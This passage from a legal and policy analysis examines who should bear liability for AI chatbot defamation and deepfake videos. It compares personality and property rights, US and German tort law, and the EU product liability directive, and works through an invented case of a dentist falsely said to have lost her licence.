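Personal rights can do most of this too. The dubbing actor in Berlin recovered a licence fee under a personal right. In 1999 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Marlene Dietrich's heir could claim damages for commercial use of her identity, and it later limited such claims to ten years after death. The Take It Down Act also provides a removal procedure without creating a property right.

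In the United States, labeling the right as property helps claims get past Section 230, but Congress could write a separate exception instead, as it did for sex trafficking in 2018.

Exclusivity is the better argument for treating the right as property, because a studio will not build a film around a replica if the actor can withdraw permission the week before release. One possible compromise is China's rule for fixed-term licences, which lets a person withdraw for a good reason but may require them to pay compensation.

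The main argument against treating the right as property is that people sign away rights they can trade. Jennifer Rothman, the law professor behind Right of Publicity Roadmap, has long opposed letting anyone own another person's identity. The bill meets part of her objection by banning sales of the right during a person's lifetime and limiting licences to ten years. But an exclusive licence for every use comes close to a sale while it lasts. A singer who had granted one to her label might need the label's permission to release a replica of her own voice. A young influencer with one offer usually cannot bargain for better terms the way performers with a strong union can.

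A property right also protects dignity poorly. Under the renewal rule, heirs who exploit a dead person's likeness keep control, while a family that wants no replicas may lose the right to object after ten years. Property can be taxed too. After Michael Jackson died, the US tax authorities valued his image and likeness at $161 million, and in 2021 a court reduced the figure to about $4 million. Heirs who face a large tax bill may have to sell licences they would rather refuse.

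Denmark's division seems better than a single property right. It gives everyone a right to refuse, and gives performers, who sell their performances for a living, something closer to copyright. The headline of World IP Review's *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill* (2026) also presents the October bill as a personality right. But a consent rule alone does not help the film extra who consents because she needs the work, so the American limits on the length and wording of licences would be worth adding.

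### Would platforms remove too much?

Trendacosta (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Tell Congress*, argues that NO FAKES would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the privacy harms that replicas cause. Experience with copyright removal requests supports this concern. In 2016 Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield found that nearly a third of the requests they sampled were of questionable validity. Most of those requests were automated, and complaints about replicas may involve more human judgement, but they are also harder to check because a platform cannot tell from a video whether the person in it agreed.

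Blackburn replies that the bill does not threaten free speech and is a tool against scams that would be illegal offline. The bill's exceptions would probably protect The Onion in court. But few disputes would reach court, because a platform would risk at least $25,000 by leaving a satirical video up and nothing under the bill by removing it in good faith.

One provision reduces this problem, but not for satire. A platform that reasonably believes a video is not a digital replica pays only actual damages if it is wrong. A realistic parody of a senator is a digital replica that is lawful only because an exception applies, so the provision does not protect a platform that correctly recognizes the parody but fears a judge might disagree. Extending the provision to platforms that reasonably believe an exception applies would be a simple fix. Dropping the notary requirement and requiring platforms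 to restore a post when the complainant does not sue would also help. These changes would weaken protection against fraudsters only a little, since few would give their real names in a counter-notice.

### False text needs no replica

Neither proposal would have helped Ashley MacIsaac, because Google's summary did not use his face or voice. The same is true for James Keene, Holmen and the doctor in Aachen. Julia Angwin's complaint about Grammarly concerns her name, which the American bill does not cover.

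Even a video can defame someone without containing a digital replica of them. For example, an invented newsreader could announce a false conviction while a genuine photograph of the victim appears on the screen.

Extending the new right to text would be a mistake, even though it would fill this gap. A replica right requires consent, which is workable for realistic copies of a face because honest speakers seldom need them. But every news article and biography describes people who may not have agreed to it, and a minister with a right to authorise descriptions of himself could veto reports of his own corruption. Written claims about people need to be judged on whether they are true, and a replica right includes no such test.

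## Should the developer, the deployer or the user pay?

A company should usually pay for false statements by its own chatbot, at least once someone has told it about them, and a user who makes and posts a fake should pay for the harm it does. As written, American and German law come fairly close to this. But the user often has no money or is anonymous, so the victim may depend on a rule that makes the company pay the user's share.

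An invented case shows how the claims fit together. A dentist who is not famous runs her own practice. Three patients ask a chatbot about her, get the false answer that she lost her licence, and cancel their appointments. She complains to the company that runs the chatbot, but a week later a fourth patient gets the same answer and cancels too. Some months later, a former patient uses the same company's video tool to make a realistic clip in which she seems to admit drilling healthy teeth for money, and he posts it on a social network under a false name. The company built the model and runs both products, so it is both developer and deployer.

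### The dentist's claims in California and Germany

In California, defamation is her best claim against the company. Section 230 probably does not protect the company. She has to prove that the statement was false and that her patients read it. Because she is not a public figure, the only fault she has to prove is negligence. The state dental board's public register proves that the statement was false. Her strongest evidence of negligence is that the fourth patient got the answer after her complaint. If she wins, she can recover her lost income and compensation for distress and damage to her reputation. Punitive damages are unlikely because they require malice or recklessness. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) predicts that few victims of AI harm will be able to prove either.

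An order to stop is harder to get. American courts very rarely forbid speech before trial, and in 2007 California's Supreme Court approved only a narrow order against repeating a statement that a court has already found defamatory. Suing is also risky because California lets defendants ask for an early ruling on claims over speech on matters of public interest. If she cannot produce enough evidence at that stage, she loses and pays the company's legal fees. She also needs her patients' screenshots, not just her own test questions, because Google argued against Starbuck that a person who "elicited" a falsehood has no claim. That account comes from Mind Matters (2025), an opinion site that mocks the argument.

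She can sue the former patient over the video, which he knew was false. Terms.Law's *Hallucinations vs Defamation* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a federal jury found the blogger Milagro Gramz liable for defaming the rapper Megan Thee Stallion in a harassment campaign that included an explicit AI-made video. The company is harder to hold liable, because it delivered the clip only to the man who ordered it. The network has Section 230 immunity.

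Germany has no single defamation claim, but section 824 of its Civil Code covers some of the same cases. Anyone who states or spreads a false fact that threatens another person's livelihood must pay for the loss if they knew or should have known it was false. A dentist who can show four cancelled appointments can use this section against the company for the chatbot's answers and against the former patient for the video.

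The American privacy torts add little. California recognises false light, and a public post that shows a dentist confessing to harming patients is highly offensive. But the state's courts tend to treat such a claim as a duplicate of the libel claim. The chatbot's answers reached only four people, which is probably too few for false light. The torts of disclosing private facts and intrusion don't apply, because nobody disclosed a true fact about her or spied on her. Germany has no separate torts of this kind.

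The right of publicity does not fit much better. California's statute covers people who knowingly use someone's face or voice on products or in advertising, and the former patient sold nothing. The statute sets a minimum award of $750 and makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees, so she might have to pay the company's. She could rely instead on the state's judge-made right and argue that revenge was an advantage to him, though she might well lose. The company sells a video tool, not her face. In Germany she could claim a licence fee only for commercial use, such as a rival practice putting the clip in an advertisement.

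Only Germany offers her a general personality right, and that right gives her the fastest remedy. If a court followed the Munich ruling against Google, it could order the company within weeks, and without proof of fault, to stop repeating the claim about her licence. To get money, she would have to prove negligence and either a loss or a serious violation. She can also get an order against the former patient, who published her likeness without consent, and the fake confession may well be serious enough for a court to compensate her for distress. She could ask for an order to stop the video tool from making more clips of her, though it is uncertain whether a German court would go as far as the Amsterdam judge did against xAI in the Offlimits case.

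In Germany the GDPR also entitles her to a correction. She can get compensation too if she proves damage, unless the company shows that it was not at fault. She can also use the GDPR against the former patient, since he posted the clip publicly. California's version of these rights is weaker. Since 2023 its residents have been able to ask large businesses to correct inaccurate personal information, and since 2025 the statute's express terms have included personal information contained in AI systems. But individuals cannot sue over a refusal, so she would depend on the state to enforce the right.

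If one company built the model and another runs the chatbot, American courts must decide whether the owner, the developer or the deployer is the publisher, as Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* points out. The deployer is the easier choice, since it showed the words to her patients and received her complaint. It could try the defence that worked in the Beijing voice case, where a deployer that reasonably trusted its supplier paid no damages. That defence is much weaker for a chatbot, because it is well known in the industry that language models make things up.

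| Interest | Developer that only supplies the model | Deployer of the chatbot and video tool | User who posts the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Unclear in both places | Damages in both for the chatbot's statement, if careless; harder for the video | Damages in both |
| Privacy torts | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | California: false light |
| Right of publicity | Nothing | Nothing | California: doubtful; Germany: a fee, only for commercial use |
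| Personality right (Germany) | Unclear | Order to stop the false statement without fault; damages if careless | Order to delete; damages |
| Data protection | Germany: perhaps, for the training | Germany: correction and compensation; California: a request, but no lawsuit | Germany: deletion and compensation |

### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply?

The American law professor Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on the cheapest cost avoider, meaning whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent the next one.

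Suppose that checking a million answers costs a company €10,000, and that each harmful error costs its victim €2,000 on average. Checking every answer then costs less than the harm it prevents only if more than five answers in a million are harmful. If only two are, the company would spend €10,000 to prevent €4,000 of harm.

Correcting a reported error costs €200 and prevents €2,000 of harm, so it is worthwhile. Dealing with reports makes sense even if many of them are wrong, as companies may object. If each mistaken report also costs €200 to handle, the benefits exceed the costs as long as more than one in ten reports is right. This is a good argument for making companies act on complaints, and it does not depend on how often chatbots make mistakes, which outsiders rarely know.

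A company can also fully check only some answers, instead of checking everything or waiting for complaints. Suppose a filter costing €900 per million answers picks out the 1% that accuse a named person of something, and the full check on those costs another €100. The company then spends €1,000 per million answers instead of €10,000, and the check pays for itself if more than 1 answer in 2 million is harmful, provided that nearly all the harmful errors are among these accusations. Such a filter should catch an answer saying that a dentist has lost her licence, which the company can then compare with a public register.

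American courts make a similar comparison in negligence cases. In a 1947 case about a barge, Judge Learned Hand treated a precaution as necessary if it cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. On these figures, a company with two harmful errors per million answers is not careless for leaving most answers unchecked, but it is careless for having no filter.

Strict liability would also make the company pay for errors that were not worth preventing. With two harmful errors per million answers and no checks, that comes to €4,000 per million answers, or less than half a cent each. A company can bear that more easily than a dentist can bear the loss of her patients. CEPA, a think tank, similarly argues that the companies creating AI should carry the cost of the risk, because small businesses and citizens now absorb most of it. But strict liability could lead companies to withhold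 accurate answers. A patient who learns that a dentist really did lose her licence benefits a great deal, but the company earns almost nothing from telling him. Holding the company liable only for negligence, and treating an ignored complaint as negligence, seems the better compromise for text.

The former patient could have prevented the harm at no cost by not making the fake video. But liability deters only people who expect to be caught and have something to lose, so the company's precautions matter too. If asking for evidence of consent costs 5 cents a video, and one video in 10,000 is a fake that costs its victim €2,000, the harm averages 20 cents a video and the check is worth making. Blocking such fakes would not deprive patients of accurate information, since they can learn about a dentist without a realistic video of something she never said.

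### False output as a design defect

In 2023 Nina Brown, a media law expert at Syracuse University, proposed applying product liability to libel by chatbots. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bots Behaving Badly* introduces her article. As in the product claims against xAI, the victim would challenge the system's design. American courts usually require a claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, so the dentist would have to describe a version of the chatbot that would not have made this mistake.

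Dickinson (2026) notes in *Law Proofing the Future* that liability for defective designs is strict in name but has drifted towards negligence. He thinks defamation law already covers AI developers if a defective design caused the publication, or if they keep publishing a falsehood after learning of it. A Georgia appeals court took a similar view of mechanical mistakes in 1983, when it allowed a libel claim over a telephone book that had printed a repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear".

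Claimants need to identify a specific precaution that the company failed to take. On The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh suggested checking that any quotation the system attributes to someone exists in its training data. He also considered having the system avoid quotations altogether. The dentist could propose checking claims about licences against the public register. Mark Walters, the radio host who sued OpenAI, lost partly because he never showed what a careful company would have done differently. A company does not have a complete defence just because its competitors skip the same check. Dickinson quotes a 1932 ruling on tugboats without radios, in which Judge Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

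A product liability claim depends on whether the chatbot counts as a product. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit held that the contents of a book are not a product, after two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, considered the question in a case about Character.AI, a companion app that a mother blamed for her son's suicide. According to AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability*, Conway treated the app as a product as far as the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The dentist would argue that the missing register check is a defect in the app, while the company would argue that her complaint is about a sentence. Both descriptions are accurate, so the outcome is hard to predict.

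Lawfare argues that AI should be classified as a product because it can cause harm on a massive scale. This argument fits suits over chatbots that endanger many users better than it fits a suit by one dentist. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that juries easily understand a story about a missing safeguard, so disclaimers and licensing terms lose much of their force once a case reaches a jury. But few cases may reach one if companies try to settle, as Brown has predicted, according to The Daily Upside's *When AI Hallucinations Amount to Defamation, Who's Liable*.

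The Constitution also limits the product theory. The Supreme Court does not allow states to impose liability without fault for false statements about matters of public concern. In 1988 it refused to let the preacher Jerry Falwell get around the actual malice rule by suing Hustler for emotional distress instead of libel. A public figure who called a chatbot's libel a design defect would probably still have to prove actual malice. The theory is therefore more useful to private people like the dentist, who have to prove only negligence anyway.

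Companies correctly object that perfect accuracy is impossible. This is a good argument against strict liability, but not against negligence liability, which has never required perfection. The harder problem is deciding how many errors are too many. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* discusses whether to define a defect by average performance, by inherent risk or by how much control users have, and adds that a chatbot that was safe at launch may change later. Dickinson describes a test by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all the humans and AI systems that do the same task. Courts using this test would not have to work out what went wrong inside the model.

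Average error rates are a better test for self-driving cars than for the dentist's case. A chatbot might make fewer mistakes about dentists than human gossips do, and still tell every patient who asks that this particular dentist has no licence. A low error rate partly answers her complaint about the first three patients, but hardly answers her complaint about the fourth, when the company needed to fix only one error. Dickinson also mentions a doctrine that presumes carelessness in the kind of accident that ordinarily happens only through carelessness. It would not cover a single hallucination, because careful companies' chatbots hallucinate too, but it might reasonably cover one that continues after a detailed complaint.

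Who pays will often depend on the technical details of the system's design. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024) finds that these details affect both immunity and liability, and it argues against blanket immunity for AI. A victim therefore needs access to the company's records, which American discovery can provide but German procedure mostly does not.

### Why EU product liability leaves out reputation

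The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable even when they are not at fault, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. After a correction in May, it will apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, one day earlier than originally set (Official Journal of the European Union, *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853*, 2026). Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that the German parliament voted on a new product liability act on 8 October, and *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that the act passed. Products that reach the market up to 8 December stay under the old act, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026).

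The directive would solve several of the dentist's problems, because courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it does not. But Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. The preamble adds that violations of privacy and purely economic loss do not trigger liability by themselves, and the dentist's cancelled appointments are purely economic loss.

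The limit follows from the directive's purpose of protecting health and property under a uniform standard. Member states may not add stricter or milder rules within its scope, so including reputation would have forced a single no-fault rule on countries that weigh reputation against free speech differently. The directive leaves the GDPR and national liability rules untouched, so the dentist keeps her other claims.

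She might still use it if the video made her ill. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, so if she needed treatment for depression, she could recover her medical costs and lost income. She would have to show that the video tool lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, for example because it makes fake confessions by real people without any check. A similar claim over the chatbot's words would be weaker, because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, because bad advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. A company would cite that ruling, though a court might treat text written by the software itself differently.

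The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to help people who have to prove fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality and let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. The Parliament's consumer protection committee called it premature and unnecessary. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The Commission said it would consider a revised proposal or another approach. In December the Parliament's legal affairs committee declined to challenge the withdrawal in court, which probably ends the proposal for good, according to Bertuzzi's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal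 won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (2025).

Fault-based claims therefore remain governed by each country's own law, as Baker McKenzie (2026) notes. The dentist lost less from the withdrawal than the headlines suggested, because the disclosure power would have covered only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and a general chatbot is not normally one of them. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems* reports that the strict liability recommended in a July 2025 study for the Parliament would also be limited to high-risk systems. The main drawback of the withdrawal is that a dentist in Munich and a dentist in another member state may get different answers about the same chatbot.

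### When the user cannot pay

Suppose a California court finds that the video cost the dentist $60,000 in lost income and awards her another $40,000 for distress. It finds the former patient 90% at fault and the company 10%, because the tool had no safeguards. Under proportionate liability, the company owes $10,000 and the dentist has to collect the rest from a man who may have nothing. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $100,000 from the company, which may then try to recover his share from him. In California, each defendant owes all of the financial loss but only its own share of the award for distress, so the company would owe $64,000. Under German law, everyone liable for the same harm owes the whole sum.

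Jurors may also blame the wrong party. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans each judged two of four invented accidents, including a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. They divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, and 36% of them blamed the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked for a new division. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts.

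That range is very wide, and the participants decided alone, without hearing lawyers. All four cases were accidents, and none involved libel. Still, the dentist has reason to worry about the result. In the kidnapping scenario, the victim's own TikTok videos had made the voice clone possible, and a lawyer could say the same about the videos on her practice's website. In the few states that deny compensation to anyone even slightly at fault, a victim could lose all compensation because of such an argument. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Telling participants about the financial effects of such rules rarely changed how they divided the fault, so jurors would probably not undermine the change by dividing fault differently.

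This seems the right rule for the video's financial harm, though it is harsh on a company that is only 10% at fault. A legislature could soften it by protecting companies that run reasonable consent checks. Colorado took a different approach in 2026 to discrimination by automated decision systems, dividing liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. That is fair between two solvent companies but does not help when one party is a man without money.

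Some users do less wrong than the former patient. Suppose one of the four patients believes the chatbot's claim and copies it into an online review. Pearson (2026) discusses a similar case, in which an older person posts an AI's text on a blog without knowing that it contains a falsehood, and asks when the user should be liable instead of the developer. *Operational Agency* (2026) would put most of the responsibility on the developer when a user is naive. A sophisticated user's malicious prompt could break the chain of causation, but a developer whose tool was easy to exploit might still have to contribute to the damages. The paper mainly concerns copyright, but its distinction between naive and malicious users works here too. The reviewer should delete the review when the dentist explains the mistake, and should pay only if he refuses to delete it or had good reason to doubt the claim.

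### Anonymous users

The dentist first has to identify the former patient. In California she can sue him as "John Doe" and ask for a subpoena to the network, but many American courts want evidence for the claim before they order a network to identify an anonymous critic. A German court can order a network to hand over an account's registration details if the post amounts to certain crimes, including criminal defamation. In both countries the network may have only a throwaway email address.

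The company whose tool made the video may know more. If the former patient paid for the tool, the company has a payment record, and an invisible watermark could connect the clip to his account. Keeping such records reduces privacy, because the company would be logging what millions of innocent people make. A sensible compromise would be to keep them only for realistic videos of real people and release them only on a court's order. If a company lets strangers make such videos without keeping any record, the victim has no one else to sue, which is a good reason to make the company pay in the user's place.

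A known company can be as hard to collect from as an unidentified person. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes over AI and found that the organisations responsible often denied responsibility or restricted people's ability to challenge them. In one case, the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which has no office or assets in the EU, did not pay its GDPR fines. Pi, Lichner and colleagues advise people to document the harm and work out early which companies helped build and run the system.

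### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own computer. If the former patient had done this, there would have been no deployer. No company would have received the dentist's complaint, kept a record or been able to block the next clip. A court could order the developer to withdraw the model, but not to remove the copies people already have.

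This matters much less for false text. If the former patient's own computer generates the false claim that the dentist has lost her licence, nobody else reads it until he repeats it, and then he is the publisher. For images and video, the developer can best prevent harm before release, for example by keeping sexual images out of the training data, though other people can undo such precautions by training the model further.

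The EU directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects, so a company selling a "nudify" app could not blame the free model inside it. Not every open-weight model qualifies for the exemption, because the directive describes software that everyone may freely use, modify and redistribute, and some well-known open-weight licences restrict how the model may be used. Supplying software in return for users' data may also count as a commercial activity.

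Making developers pay for everything strangers do with a free model would probably stop them from publishing such models, which researchers and small companies rely on. Exempting them completely would reward a developer who released a model knowing that people mostly wanted it for fake nudes. A better rule would require developers to take reasonable precautions before release, and hold people fully liable if they adapt a model to imitate a particular person, as Tennessee's ELVIS Act may already do. The Tennessee teenagers' suit may give some guidance, because it now includes Stability AI, which is known for publishing its image models.

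### Terms that shift the loss

AI companies also use contracts to decide who pays. Their terms of service commonly tell users to check the output, limit what users can recover and make them responsible for what they publish. Some include an indemnity, a promise by the user to cover the company's costs if somebody else sues over the user's content. Even with an indemnity, the company would still owe the dentist the same amount and could only seek repayment from the former patient, who may be unable to pay.

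Arbitration clauses can affect her directly. They send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, usually without a jury and often without the option of a class action. A victim who never accepted the terms is not normally bound by them. But if the dentist has an account to write letters with the chatbot, the company may argue that the clause also covers her libel claim. Jeffery Battle's claim against Microsoft went to arbitration. Some companies let new users opt out for free within a few weeks. In Germany an arbitration agreement binds a consumer only if both sides have signed it in a separate document, so a click is not enough. A dentist who opens an account for her practice does not count as a consumer, so she has less protection.

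Nguyen and colleagues expect a separate developer and deployer to settle their shares by contract, since both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate. This is realistic for Microsoft and OpenAI but less so for a small website that compares dentists using a large developer's model. The website usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, which may make the website responsible for everything the chatbot writes. Several large providers promise to cover business customers against copyright claims, but usually not against defamation claims. If a dentist wins a defamation claim against the website, it could bear a loss that only the developer could have prevented. Courts could reduce the problem by refusing to enforce such terms when the developer knew about the error and left it in the model.
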